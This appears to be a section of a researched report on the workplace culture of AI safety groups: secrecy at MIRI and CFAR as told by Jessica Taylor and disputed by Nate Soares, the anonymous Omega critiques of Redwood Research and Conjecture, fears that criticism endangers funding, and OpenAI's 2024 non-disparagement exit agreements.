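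In February 2026, Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture, sided with Krueger in the argument about plain speaking. He accused AI policy groups of worrying about respectability when most politicians had never heard that superintelligent AI might cause human extinction. He pointed to ControlAI, a campaign group whose plan he had helped devise. It had briefed British lawmakers directly about extinction, and more than 100 had backed its campaign.

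More cautious people in the field worry about using up political support too early. Carl Shulman, a former MIRI researcher whom Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*, has argued that any willingness to pause would do more good later, when AI is more dangerous, and that a voluntary pause now could waste it. Alfour's figures are good evidence against the prediction that politicians wouldn't listen. They are much weaker evidence that those politicians would vote for a law that cost their country money, and they can't show whether support won now will last until the time when Shulman thinks it will be needed.

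## What have former staff and outside critics said about the groups' internal culture?

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 until June 2017, has given the most detailed public account of working at a safety group. She chose MIRI over a job at Google, helped develop logical induction there, and has said she does not regret going. But in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a LessWrong post from October 2021, she described researchers hiding their projects from one another and said she became afraid to criticise the organisation.

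### Secrets between colleagues

In early 2017, by Taylor's account, MIRI's leaders began to expect AGI sooner, and MIRI became very secretive about its research. Many of her colleagues had secret projects, about which she learned almost nothing. She says MIRI told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that they had a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who would introduce people with similar projects. This was at least 17 months before MIRI told the public about its nondisclosed-by-default rule.

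The justification she remembers for secrecy is the one MIRI later gave in public, that open research could help someone build a dangerous system. But people around her applied it to much more than research. When she wanted to write a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, others discouraged her because they thought AGI would come sooner if the subject were discussed openly by rationalists, the community interested in better reasoning that grew up around LessWrong. She has since published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they are. She also recalls executives discouraging her from revealing things that would harm the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR, which is an ordinary corporate concern unrelated to the risk of spreading dangerous information.

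Taylor's December 2021 follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, argues that nobody could check the justification for MIRI's secrecy. According to Taylor, MIRI made extraordinary claims to its staff and donors about its importance. It withheld the information they needed to judge those claims, saying it was dangerous, and withheld the evidence of that danger for the same reason. Larks had described a similar problem for donors in 2018. If Taylor is right, MIRI's salaried researchers were not much better able to judge its claims than donors were.

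She believes MIRI put secrecy ahead of making progress at a decent pace, and that its rules led researchers to suspect each other's motives and their own. She also says the secrecy contributed to serious harm to her wellbeing, because her job required her to think about frightening possibilities that she could discuss with few people. She names many other influences, so it is hard to tell from her account how much of the harm came from secrecy.

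### What the replies disputed and confirmed

Soares, who had been Taylor's boss, replied that she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. He also thought she had misunderstood several conversations, and said the two of them had regularly miscommunicated before she left. He was uneasy about replying at all, in case people concluded that a former employer would turn up to contest any complaint. Their main disagreements were these:

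| What Taylor reported | What Soares replied |
|---|---|
| MIRI told researchers not to ask about each other's projects | Various researchers wanted closed projects and argued at length about what to keep private; he told them to come to him if they had trouble |
| He told her that the pieces needed for AGI probably already existed and that she could work out how to assemble them | He had remarked in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the pieces existed; he did not mean that this was likely |
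| He often said "we" must use a narrow AI to take a drastic step that would secure the future | This was his best concrete idea, in which he had no great confidence, and "we" meant humanity, not MIRI |
| He objected to an outside critic distracting "his" employees | He recalled asking a different researcher, about a different visitor, whether they really wanted to have the conversations |

Taylor added corrections or clarifications to her posts on the last three points but held firm on the first. She remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from leadership, and complaining about it. MIRI may have changed the rule after that. Not everyone remembers it, but she says that in a later conversation Yudkowsky did not dispute that it had once existed.

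Another commenter had the impression that many MIRI researchers liked the strictness, because keeping quiet was easier than working out what they could say. Taylor answered that the rule was compulsory. Both may be right, since a compulsory rule can still suit most people under it. The two sides agree that some MIRI researchers kept projects from their colleagues and that Soares was the person to talk to about it, but they disagree about who wanted the arrangement and how strict it was.

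Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist blogger, argued that Taylor had left out the influence of a circle of MIRI's critics to which she had belonged, and blamed that circle for much of the harm she described. He later added a note saying that the man he had named as its central figure disagreed. Taylor replied that she had already felt something was wrong before she talked to the circle about it. Readers' votes had given her post a score of more than 200 before Alexander commented. By December, according to *Occupational Infohazards*, it had fallen to 61, while his comment stood at 382. If Alexander was right, MIRI deserves less of the blame for the harm, but his argument has no bearing on whether MIRI's researchers could ask each other about their work.

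One reader went through the follow-up point by point and complained that Taylor often presented her own inferences as events. For example, she quoted a friend who called MIRI's rule a standard cult tactic because it stopped people from talking to each other. The reader replied that cults do this to prevent members from comparing notes about mistreatment, whereas MIRI's rule covered only research. The distinction is fair, although people who are nervous about what they may discuss at work might also say less about their managers.

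The plainest admission came from Anna Salamon, who ran CFAR at the time. In a comment that Taylor quotes, Salamon wrote, "I hoarded information to have more control of people". She also wrote that she had been more manipulative than she let on, though she had not said things she believed false. This is strong evidence about CFAR, since Salamon had good reason not to write it. It is much weaker evidence about MIRI, and several people objected that Taylor treated the two organisations as one.

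### The comparison with classified work

One commenter wrote that people who work for military and intelligence agencies would find MIRI's rules quite normal. They need a security clearance, they may not discuss a project even within a small group unless a colleague has a "valid need to know", and they may not admit that some projects exist. Another explained that restricting information this way limits the damage when somebody slips. Suppose ten people each have an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a secret in a given year. If all ten know it, the chance of a leak is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98^10), but if only three know it, the chance is about 6 per cent. There was also an argument for setting up a secrecy policy early, because it may be too late once an organisation knows it has a dangerous secret.

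Taylor replied that the rule she objected to protected almost nothing. A researcher could have admitted to having a secret project without revealing what it was, and knowing who had secrets would hardly help anyone build an AI. She seems right about that rule, but she does not address the case for restricting who knows the contents of a project.

Government secrecy also comes with safeguards that MIRI seems to have mostly lacked. The US government investigates people before giving them a clearance, and neither Taylor nor Soares describes anything similar at MIRI. A 2009 executive order set out who could classify information and required them to set a date or event for its release. The order banned classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment, and it banned retaliation against staff who challenged a decision. At MIRI, people disagreed four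 years later about whether the rule had existed, which suggests that nobody had a written copy. Taylor did complain, but could do so only to the people in charge of the policy.

US agencies also have inspectors general, and defence officials check how contractors handle secrets. Nobody in the dispute mentioned an outsider with a comparable role at MIRI, and Larks knew of no trusted reader in 2018. A small charity could hardly copy the government's whole secrecy system, but writing a page of rules with an end date would have taken very little effort.

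The government's system would not have solved all of Taylor's problems, though. One commenter imagined that intelligence agencies employ therapists with whom staff can talk about secret work. But another, who had done classified work for an American company, had the strong impression that employees who reported financial or mental health problems might lose their clearance, and that some people who lose their clearance also lose their job.

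### Why people compared MIRI with Leverage

Taylor modelled her post on an account Zoe Curzi published on 13 October 2021 about her time at Leverage Research. Leverage began in 2011 to improve the world by whatever means worked best, and became known for psychological research intended to make people more capable. It was not an AI safety group. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers), describes Leverage's field as "early stage science".

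People read the two accounts together because Leverage, MIRI and CFAR belonged to overlapping social circles in the San Francisco Bay Area. One writer had also claimed that established rationalist communities had excellent norms that protected them from what happened at Leverage. Taylor thought this was definitely false and went through Curzi's account looking for parallels.

In the passages that Taylor quotes, Curzi says a supervisor told her that Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders, might be the best philosopher who had ever lived. She describes trainers who did "vulnerable, deep psychological work" with people they also lived with, made funding decisions about or relied on for friendship. Taylor recognised both the reverence for a leader and the amateur psychology, but noted differences. Leverage asked departing members to agree informally not to speak badly of it, whereas nobody pressed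 Taylor to sign anything when she left MIRI. MIRI also had not overloaded her calendar.

Someone who knew MIRI and CFAR well guessed that a typical American observer would be at least ten times more horrified by life on Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019 than by life at either organisation. The same person thought that many workplaces were pretty bad for many people.

Leverage's original project broke up in 2019, and Leverage Research describes the restructuring that followed as an attempt to apply the lessons of the breakup. The organisation introduced clear reporting lines and set working hours, separated work from personal life, and communicated much more with the public. These changes address several of the problems Curzi described, although they came before she published her account. In December 2021 Leverage's former head of operations wrote a long essay defending attempts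 to do hard things.

Most of this had been hard for outsiders to learn. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* observed that people in Leverage's circles knew the basic facts, but nobody had set them out publicly in one place. By then Anders was seeking money in a new field, where potential funders were less likely to have heard these facts.

### Testimony without a survey

Nobody appears to have published a staff survey or a systematic study of culture inside AI safety groups. McLean's interviews covered the field's mistakes rather than its workplaces. The evidence is personal testimony, mostly from people who felt strongly enough to write.

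Testimony can show that something happened, especially when the other party confirms it, as Soares and Salamon partly did, but not how common the experience was. For example, a pseudonymous commenter claimed that CFAR's staff felt alienated from the rest of society and looked down on outsiders as "normies". One former employee replied that this "zero percent" matched their experience, and that their friendships outside the community had grown while they worked there. Another person who knew CFAR from the inside called several of the commenter's claims flatly false. All three may have been honest, since they could have worked there in different years or had different friends.

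Testimony also cannot show that safety groups are worse than other employers. Taylor thought that ordinary companies often harm their staff, and she knew a former senior manager at Google who seemed worse off than she was. To settle the matter, someone would have to ask the same questions of all of a group's former staff and of people who had left comparable workplaces.

### Why objections may fail inside a group

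Critics have suggested that people in these groups might keep objections to themselves or fail to persuade anyone, partly because high stakes make ordinary complaints seem petty. If someone believes that a blog post would raise the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, then with about eight billion people alive, they would expect it to cause eight deaths on average. A researcher's unhappiness about a rule hardly matters by comparison. Taylor describes this pressure, writing that she worried about "destroying everything" by doubting what her colleagues believed.

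But the same calculation can favour speaking up. If a complaint would improve a group's work enough to lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, suppressing it also means eight more expected deaths. In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor objects that people constantly encouraged her to think about the harm publishing could do, but not about its benefits or the harm concealment could do.

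Work, housing and friendship can also overlap, which makes dissent riskier. Taylor spent most of her social life in the community, and one of her closest friends there was a housemate. Much of this time went on "debugging", the community's name for helping someone overcome a psychological obstacle. Professional therapists avoid treating people they know, but CFAR's staff debugged colleagues. Taylor had heard that they mixed this with discussions of office conflicts that could end with someone leaving. In such a conversation, a manager might treat an employee's disagreement as a personal problem to fix.

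There is little evidence that this overlap suppresses dissent, because nobody has counted how many staff live with colleagues or asked whether they speak up less. The overlap included senior staff, since Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers when Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI. It also has benefits. Friends may tell each other unwelcome things they would never put in a memo, and Taylor made many of her later friends through MIRI and LessWrong.

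The third explanation is deference to a few respected thinkers. When Taylor doubted that AGI was near, someone told her she must think she was better at reasoning than Yudkowsky. She notes that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this argument. She also recalls Salamon objecting that a critic was lowering a colleague's opinion of Yudkowsky. Salamon's concern, as Taylor recalls it, was that people would no longer agree on who the leader was. Salamon later said she had been worried about bias, since the critic gave people only reasons to think less of Yudkowsky.

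MIRI's position in the field may have encouraged deference. *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field* calls MIRI a "central point of failure for learning and secrecy". For years MIRI was the default choice for anyone who wanted to work on AI safety or donate to it, yet in some research areas outsiders did not know what it had tried or why those attempts had failed. People could see that MIRI's researchers were pessimistic about an approach but could not check their reasons.

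A researcher who later worked with Soares on a private project gave an example of how this could happen without anyone demanding obedience. The team worried that sharing its ideas would carry a 15 per cent chance of a large capabilities externality. Suppose that success would do ten times as much good as the externality would do harm. If the harm counts as 1, the expected harm of working openly is 0.15. With a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected benefit is 10 × 0.10 = 1, so working openly is clearly worthwhile. With a 1 per cent chance, the expected benefit is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so working openly does more harm than good. The researcher said that it was hard to tell a 10 per cent chance from a 1 per cent one. A decision like this therefore depends almost entirely on whose intuition the team follows, and the researcher said that Soares trusted his own over any argument they managed to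 put into words.

Deference is sometimes sensible. If 25 researchers each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, a majority of them will be right about 85 per cent of the time. If they all copy the majority view of three leaders whose judgement is no better than theirs, that falls to 65 per cent. But if each leader is right 80 per cent of the time, the copiers will be right about 90 per cent of the time, which is better than if they had thought for themselves. Whether staff should defer therefore depends on how good their leaders' judgement is, which is hard for them to measure when the results are decades away or secret.

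### Is the whole field too insular?

Ford's criticism of weak peer review, in Transformer, is part of a wider complaint that the field is insular. She argues that safety researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but lost some of its strengths by building their own intellectual community outside universities. Her readers disagreed about how serious this is, and some thought it was an advantage.

One reader who runs an AI safety programme agreed with her. The reader wrote that the field has a start-up mindset and does not spend enough time checking its reasoning and assumptions. The reader's main example was interpretability. AI companies had promoted it as a possible answer to long-term risks, but the reader claimed that their leading researchers were not prepared to map out its limits. This claim goes too far, since Anthropic's interpretability papers have discussed their own limitations at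 some length, although the researchers chose which limitations to report.

Another reader thought the field was fortunate to include companies, government institutes, start-ups, charities, universities and a few independent researchers, and doubted that academia would come out ahead in a fair comparison. This variety helps, especially when the organisations disagree about methods, but they are less independent than they look if they hire from each other and depend on the same main funder.

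Some of these organisations have done things that are better signs of openness. According to a third reader, the UK AI Security Institute ran a £15 million grant round and could fund only half the projects it wanted to, which suggests that researchers elsewhere were interested. The same reader pointed out that the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had worked closely with those behind *AI as Normal Technology*, who expect AI to change society slowly. Collaboration between rivals like these is a stronger answer to Ford than advertising or conference sponsorship, because each side is likely to notice what the other takes for granted.

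The most hostile reader said that every fast-moving field is insular and has to be. On this view, academics do predictable work because grant committees reward it, and they apply for money when a project is already 90 per cent finished. Many academics would admit some truth in this. But a safety researcher who relies on Coefficient Giving must also please a grant committee, and has fewer alternatives if it rejects an application.

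Several people asked for something more modest than academic peer review. One welcomed OpenAI's decision to follow Anthropic in starting an alignment research blog, since informal posts make it easier for outsiders to follow the work and join in. The same reader found it hard to trust a system in which companies judge the safety of their own models. A blog does not solve that problem, because the company still decides what to post.

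## Why do so few people criticise these groups openly?

Jessica Taylor published her account of MIRI under her own name, but more than four years after leaving. The most detailed public criticism of two younger groups, Redwood Research and Conjecture, came from anonymous writers, who posted the series *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* on the EA Forum in 2023 under the name Omega.

### Who the critics said they were

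Omega's first post, about Redwood, appeared at the end of March. It described the writers as two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience and one junior, and some others who had spent a lot of time in the Bay Area community. By July, Omega described its main authors as one experienced researcher and one person without a technical background. The writers said they would have liked to sign their work but thought it professionally unwise. They also warned readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

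Omega wanted to help people looking for jobs in the field. Newcomers tend to apply to the best-known groups, but most criticism of those groups circulates in private conversations that junior people don't hear. Omega's series would cover groups that received more than $10 million a year and had little outside evaluation. It left out MIRI and OpenAI because others had already criticised them at length.

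Neither of the groups it chose clearly met the threshold. Conjecture had raised roughly $10 million in 2022. Redwood had received more than that each year, but it spent a third of its money on an office shared with other organisations, which left about $7 million a year for its own work.

The Redwood post took Omega at least 50 hours, and answering comments took at least ten more. The Conjecture post followed in June. Omega also planned posts on Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and Redwood's shared office, but does not appear to have published any of them.

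### The case against Redwood

Omega counted just over $21 million in funding for Redwood since 2021, about $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. Omega wrote in its post that a third had gone to Constellation, the shared office, but commenters still used the full figure. After Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, objected, Omega edited the post to make the smaller figure, $14 million, clearer.

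The post also said at first that Open Philanthropy had given more to Redwood than to any other non-profit lab. A commenter pointed out the $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was a non-profit at the time. The member of Omega who replied had not known about the grant and corrected the post, but argued that OpenAI was a poor comparison because it later took large commercial investments. The gap was surprising for people evaluating the field's funding, since the grant was one of Open Philanthropy's best known.

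Omega complained that Redwood had few senior machine-learning researchers and had let some of the more experienced ones go. Its most experienced researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which Omega considered equivalent to a new PhD. The same commenter replied that machine learning is a young field and that many of its research scientists did not start with a PhD in it. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, defended its chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris. He thought Shlegeris was worse at running experiments than most people with machine-learning PhDs, but a stronger researcher overall. Some of Omega's contributors then formed a higher opinion of Shlegeris.

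Omega also found Redwood's output disappointing for the money. It estimated that Redwood could have produced research of the same quality and quantity for $4 million to $8 million over two years. It said that conferences had accepted only two Redwood papers, and that much of the group's work had never been shared outside it. Thomas agreed that Redwood was producing too little. He blamed its structure and management, and called its rapid growth its most important error. But he disagreed about which project was the most significant, and denied that Redwood had failed to study earlier research before starting a project that later failed. Steinhardt argued more broadly that Omega's method would make any ambitious research programme look bad, because it is easy to explain why a project was bound to fail once it has failed.

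Thomas also revealed that Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both of Open Philanthropy, had warned him several times about growing too fast. The warnings bear on Omega's suspicion that Redwood's ties to Open Philanthropy, its funder, had softened the funder's judgement. One of Open Philanthropy's co-chief executives sat on Redwood's board, some of Redwood's leaders and board members had personal relationships with Open Philanthropy's grantmakers, and many Open Philanthropy staff worked at Constellation. A commenter replied that it is normal and responsible for a large funder to have a board seat. The ties evidently did not stop Open Philanthropy's staff from criticising Redwood in private. But Redwood did not take the advice, and people deciding whether to work there could not have known about it.

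The allegations about Redwood's workplace came mostly from unnamed current and former staff. They said managers had dismissed people with little warning and kept some on trial for months, in one case four. Some people who used Constellation said they felt pressure to agree with its more influential members. Omega added that other Bay Area organisations had similar problems. Redwood told Omega privately that it disagreed with the claim that its leaders did not prioritise work culture. Thomas said publicly that he felt bad that rapid growth had contributed to some people's unexpectedly bad experiences.

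One commenter said that they learned from an automated email that Redwood had ended a short contract early, and that several staff did not reply to them. After talking to Shlegeris, the commenter added that it seemed to have been a communication problem. Omega removed one complaint about Constellation after the person who had described the incident said it had happened elsewhere.

### The case against Conjecture

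The Conjecture post was harsher. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* described most of the company's published research as low-quality and said that all of it combined would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, one of the less demanding kinds of academic publication. Conjecture agreed that its output had been weak and pointed out that it had already said so in public.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the comparison unfair because Conjecture had labelled most of this work as preliminary. He said some of it had led independent researchers he knew to change direction. Omega was glad to hear this but thought $10 million and a team of twenty was a lot to commit to speculative work. At $300,000 a year, $10 million would fund one researcher for 33 years.

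Conjecture had grown from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22. Omega thought Conjecture should have found a promising line of research before expanding, because a larger staff makes it harder to change research direction. Hobbhahn doubted that outsiders knew enough to say when a company should hire.

Omega also saw no clear plan at Conjecture for balancing profit and safety. The founders controlled most of the votes, and venture capitalists owned about a third of the company. Omega suggested giving voting control to an independent board once Conjecture passed a certain value. Conjecture replied that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were the companies trying to build superintelligence, and that anyone worried about a race should oppose them. Conjecture may be right about the race, but it did not explain who would restrain it if its investors wanted something unsafe.

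The most serious allegations concerned Conjecture's dealings with outsiders. Citing confidential sources, Omega said that Conjecture had expressed much more interest in products to investors than to safety funders, and had exaggerated its standing in the field to officials. Omega also said that Conjecture's staff reacted defensively to criticism. Conjecture called the post "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and said it could not properly answer references to private conversations because Omega had obscured the details.

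Conjecture in turn accused Omega of taking most of the post from a confidential discussion in August 2022 with FTX's charitable fund and about 15 people who recommended grants for it. It said that one of the post's authors had therefore either taken part or received a leak. Omega denied this, saying that more than 90 per cent of the post came from public information and its own impressions, but it removed a reference to one conversation and some figures about planned growth. Conjecture offered to debate its critics and to publish the whole discussion if the other participants agreed. Omega said it had no time for a public debate, which would also have been awkward for people concealing their names.

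### What readers could check for themselves

Many of the claims did not depend on who was making them. Readers could look up grants, count papers and, if they had the expertise, read the research. They could also check the arithmetic. For example, Omega said that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley academic group that received about $3 million a year. That ratio appears to include the money for Constellation:

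$21 million / 2 years / $3 million ≈ 3.5

$14 million / 2 years / $3 million ≈ 2.3

With the $14 million figure that Omega told people to use, Redwood had a little over twice as much money. Omega could still reasonably ask whether Redwood produced twice as much, but the comparison was less damaging than it looked.

Readers could also check the claim that Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, had overstated an achievement as a student. In 2019 he said he had reproduced GPT-2, OpenAI's language model. Researchers compare such models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. Lower is better. On one standard text Leahy's model scored 43.79, while the OpenAI model of the same size scored 18.34 and the smallest GPT-2 scored 29.41. Leahy had publicly admitted that his testing was flawed, and Omega credited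 him for that. The evidence was solid, but a mistake he made as a student and acknowledged four years earlier is a weak guide to how he runs a company.

The claims about investors were different because they depended on confidential sources. Omega said its sources had spoken either to the investors or to Conjecture leaders involved in the negotiations. Hobbhahn had talked to current and former staff, who told him that Leahy had been very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought it reasonable to presume that venture capitalists want profits, but that could not show what Leahy had told them. One reader said that the use of confidential sources had reduced the matter to "he said / she said".

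Readers also had to take it on trust that Redwood's unpublished research was generally worse than its published research. Omega said that some reviewers of its draft had seen the unpublished work, but didn't say who they were or what they had read.

### The right to know one's accuser

After the Conjecture post, another forum user called on Omega to immediately disclose its authors' funding, employers and conflicts of interest. The user appealed to the right to face one's accuser, and argued that anonymous attacks on people's character and competence were obviously open to abuse. This user was also writing under a false name. A commenter observed that if people needed a disposable account even to criticise an anonymous critic, they must be very afraid of speaking openly, which seemed to support Omega's choice to stay anonymous.

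The right to face an accuser comes mainly from criminal trials, where the accused may lose their liberty. Omega could not punish anyone, but it advised against funding Conjecture and, in the first version of the post, against working there. Within days it softened the advice about working there, saying that it would generally recommend most other safety groups above Conjecture. Such advice could badly harm a small company if it was wrong.

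The undisclosed interests are a stronger objection than the anonymity. Omega named other places that could have used more money, including the non-profits Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, and the academic groups of David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. If one of its authors worked for any of these, Omega was recommending a colleague or an employer. Nothing suggests this, but readers could not rule it out. Readers did know that Thomas had a reason to defend Redwood and that Steinhardt had advised it, and could judge their comments accordingly.

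But full disclosure would probably have identified the authors. In another forum comment, Thomas estimated that very roughly 100 people were doing alignment research to reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. He guessed that 30 worked at alignment organisations, 30 at AI companies, 30 in universities and 10 independently. Few of them can have had four years' experience and close knowledge of the Bay Area, so naming an employer might have left only one or two candidates.

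The user who demanded disclosure also suggested, as a compromise, that a small panel of trusted people from different organisations privately check an anonymous critic's credentials, funding and biases. Academic journals similarly keep a reviewer's name from the author but not from the editor. A panel could have told readers whether Omega's experience was real and whether anyone worked for a rival. It would have been less able to establish what Leahy told his investors, unless the sources agreed to talk to it. In such a small field, the panel's members would also need to be free of close ties to either side, and critics would have to trust them not to talk.

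### Who pays for criticism

A critic takes on nearly all the work and risk of a critique, while everyone shares the benefit. In an invented example, a critique takes 60 hours to write, at $75 an hour, and signing it brings a 5 per cent chance of losing a $150,000 job or grant, so the expected cost to the critic is $12,000. The critique improves the use of a $10 million budget by 1 per cent, which is worth $100,000, or $100 each when shared equally among a thousand people. Anonymity cuts the risk to 1 per cent and the expected cost to $6,000, but it also halves the benefit to $50 each because readers trust the critique less.

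| | Signed | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's time | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Expected loss of income | $7,500 | $1,500 |
| Total cost to the critic | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Benefit to everyone | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Critic's share of the benefit | $100 | $50 |

Both critiques would be valuable, but a purely self-interested person would write neither. Real critics also have other motives, such as conscience, anger and rivalry. If self-interest keeps most people quiet, those who do write may be unusually public-spirited or unusually aggrieved, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

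Omega struggled to find more technical contributors, reporting that few people want to do unpaid, anonymous work that might attract a lot of hostility. Omega's non-technical author was upset by the reaction to the Conjecture post and thought commenters might have been gentler with a named author. Anonymous critics protect their careers but give up professional credit for good work.

Most of the improvements readers asked for would have required more unpaid work. They wanted Omega to make practical recommendations, give a more balanced evaluation and explain why it was writing the critiques at all. Omega accepted much of this and planned to hire a copyeditor and test its drafts on typical readers. One commenter thought a group set up to look for faults made the whole community feel hostile. Another strongly disagreed with both critiques but offered to help with the next ones because they thought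 the field needed more of them.

Hobbhahn argued that public advice against working somewhere needs very strong evidence, since many readers lack the background to judge it. Shah disagreed, arguing that an organisation always has a reason to recommend itself, whereas a person who advises against it usually gains nothing and may lose by it. He added that the organisation will correct mistakes in a critique, but hardly anyone corrects exaggerated praise. He concluded that readers should, if anything, demand less proof from critics than from supporters. Hobbhahn changed his mind and agreed that the standard for critics should be no higher. Shah's point about corrections fits the Redwood post, whose errors about funding came out in the comments, but it doesn't apply to confidential allegations, which an organisation can't correct if it doesn't know the details.

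Critics may also never learn whether their criticism changed anything. According to the Redwood Research staff profile *Nate Thomas*, Thomas was chief executive for two years, now runs Constellation as a separate research centre, and remains chair of Redwood's board. Omega had criticised both Redwood's management and its role in running the office, but nothing public shows that the critique influenced the change of chief executive or Constellation's separation. Thomas's reply drew on notes he had made over the previous months, so he was already thinking about many of the same problems.

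Conjecture offered to help create a standard questionnaire about plans and beliefs for every AI organisation to answer. This would shift some of the research from critics to the groups, though the groups would still be describing themselves.

### Does criticism put funding at risk?

Several critics have said that people keep quiet for fear of losing money. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, published a critique of their field under their own names. They reported that senior scholars had told them privately that criticising prominent effective altruists might lose them funding from donors such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. In January 2023 an anonymous group wrote that many effective altruists probably agreed with its criticisms but had stayed silent to protect their careers, their place in the community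 and their chances of future grants.

These accounts are evidence that people were afraid, but not that anyone had lost a grant for speaking out. Omega gave no example of this either. The fear would be understandable even if no funder had ever punished a critic, because Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplies so much of the field's money. A researcher whose application fails can rarely tell whether past criticism contributed.

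Pressure can also come from sources other than funders. When Omega wrote about Conjecture, the company was handling the money and legal arrangements in London for two training programmes, MATS and ARENA. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* suggested that people who hoped to join the programmes might hesitate to criticise Conjecture, and urged the programmes to find a more neutral sponsor. The concern about a conflict of interest was reasonable, but Omega did not report that anyone had held back. Contracts also restrict what some people can say, and Omega expected confidentiality agreements to limit Anthropic's reply to Omega's planned post.

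Open Philanthropy's own statements don't describe a policy of avoiding critics. When it explained why its early grants to MIRI were small, it cited the research itself and the lack of support for it among AI researchers. In 2023 it offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. But an essay about AI timelines is much less awkward for a funder than one criticising a group it supports.

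The fear became more credible in 2024, when Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's money, said it would stop supporting several smaller causes. Dustin Moskovitz explained in the forum discussion that grants used up his attention and reputation as well as his money. A donor who thinks this way has a reason to avoid outspoken grantees, who can bring controversy. But avoiding embarrassment is different from punishing criticism, and at least one grantee has criticised the field openly. Transformer published Celia Ford's criticism of the field's insularity, including its ties to funders, while Coefficient Giving was Transformer's main funder.

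Richard Ngo made the clearest admission of suppressing criticism, and it did not involve a funder. In 2026 he said that he had once voted down a post critical of OpenAI because he was afraid of alienating the company. Forum users' votes help determine how prominently a post appears, and other readers can't see who cast them. One vote has little effect, but if many people vote down a post out of caution, the critic may mistake that caution for a judgement that the argument was bad. Ngo's vote is known only because he mentioned it, so nobody can say how common such votes are.

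Ngo now wants people in the field to hold each other to account. One reply was that people get no credit for restraint or for dissenting early. Jan Kulveit's group got none for deciding not to write up ways of getting more out of language models. Early critics seem alarmist or disloyal until events support them, and by then many others agree. Critics who signed and dated their objections can at least point to them later, but whoever wrote Omega would first have to reveal their identity.

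## How do contracts limit what staff and partners can say?

A contract can restrict people more than the fear of losing a job or a grant does, because it can make speaking a breach and set the penalty in advance. Two kinds of term do this, and people often confuse them because the same exit document may contain both.

A confidentiality agreement bars a former employee from disclosing protected information, such as an unreleased model's test results, but usually still allows them to say that the company's published safety plan is inadequate. A non-disparagement clause would forbid that criticism too, because it protects the company's reputation. A company can already sue for defamation over damaging falsehoods, so the clause mainly lets it restrict true statements and honest opinions.

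Employers have reasons for such clauses. A manager at another technology company wrote that the company pays fairly generous severance in return for them, and believed they had prevented a few unfair attacks. An employer often can't answer a former employee's story without revealing private facts about that person. The employee can also refuse the money. These arguments are decent for an ordinary software business but much weaker for an organisation that asks the public to trust its judgement about AI, because its former staff are among the few people who know whether it deserves that trust.

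A clause does more damage if its existence is secret. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a company is careless or careful. Each person who leaves a careless company has a 20 per cent chance of criticising it in public, against 2 per cent at a careful one. Ten people leave and none of them complains:

P(careless, given ten silences) = 0.8^10 / (0.8^10 + 0.98^10) ≈ 0.12

The outsider is now fairly confident that the company is careful. But if all ten have signed a clause that keeps them quiet whatever they think, their silence is no evidence, and the outsider should still put the chance that the company is careful at 50 per cent. An outsider who knew about the clause could allow for it. Keeping the clause secret also hurts people who left on good terms, since nobody can tell their silence from that of someone under contract.

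### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. She wrote that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

OpenAI's equity documents required departing employees to sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days or lose their units. The release OpenAI then sent them also contained a non-disparagement clause. In two cases Vox reviewed, the employee had seven days to decide whether to sign.

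Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, which left him free to talk about the terms. Refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his apology, in which he said he had not known about the provision and should have. Vox then reported that his signature was on documents giving the company broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without noticing what they allowed. A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out, because people who obey it never find out whether the company was bluffing.

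On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company released most of them from their non-disparagement clauses, except where the agreement was mutual and the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Forum users guessed, without confirmation, that some of the people who left to found Anthropic had mutual agreements. If they were right, some of Anthropic's leaders might not be free to answer when outsiders ask them to assess OpenAI's safety record.

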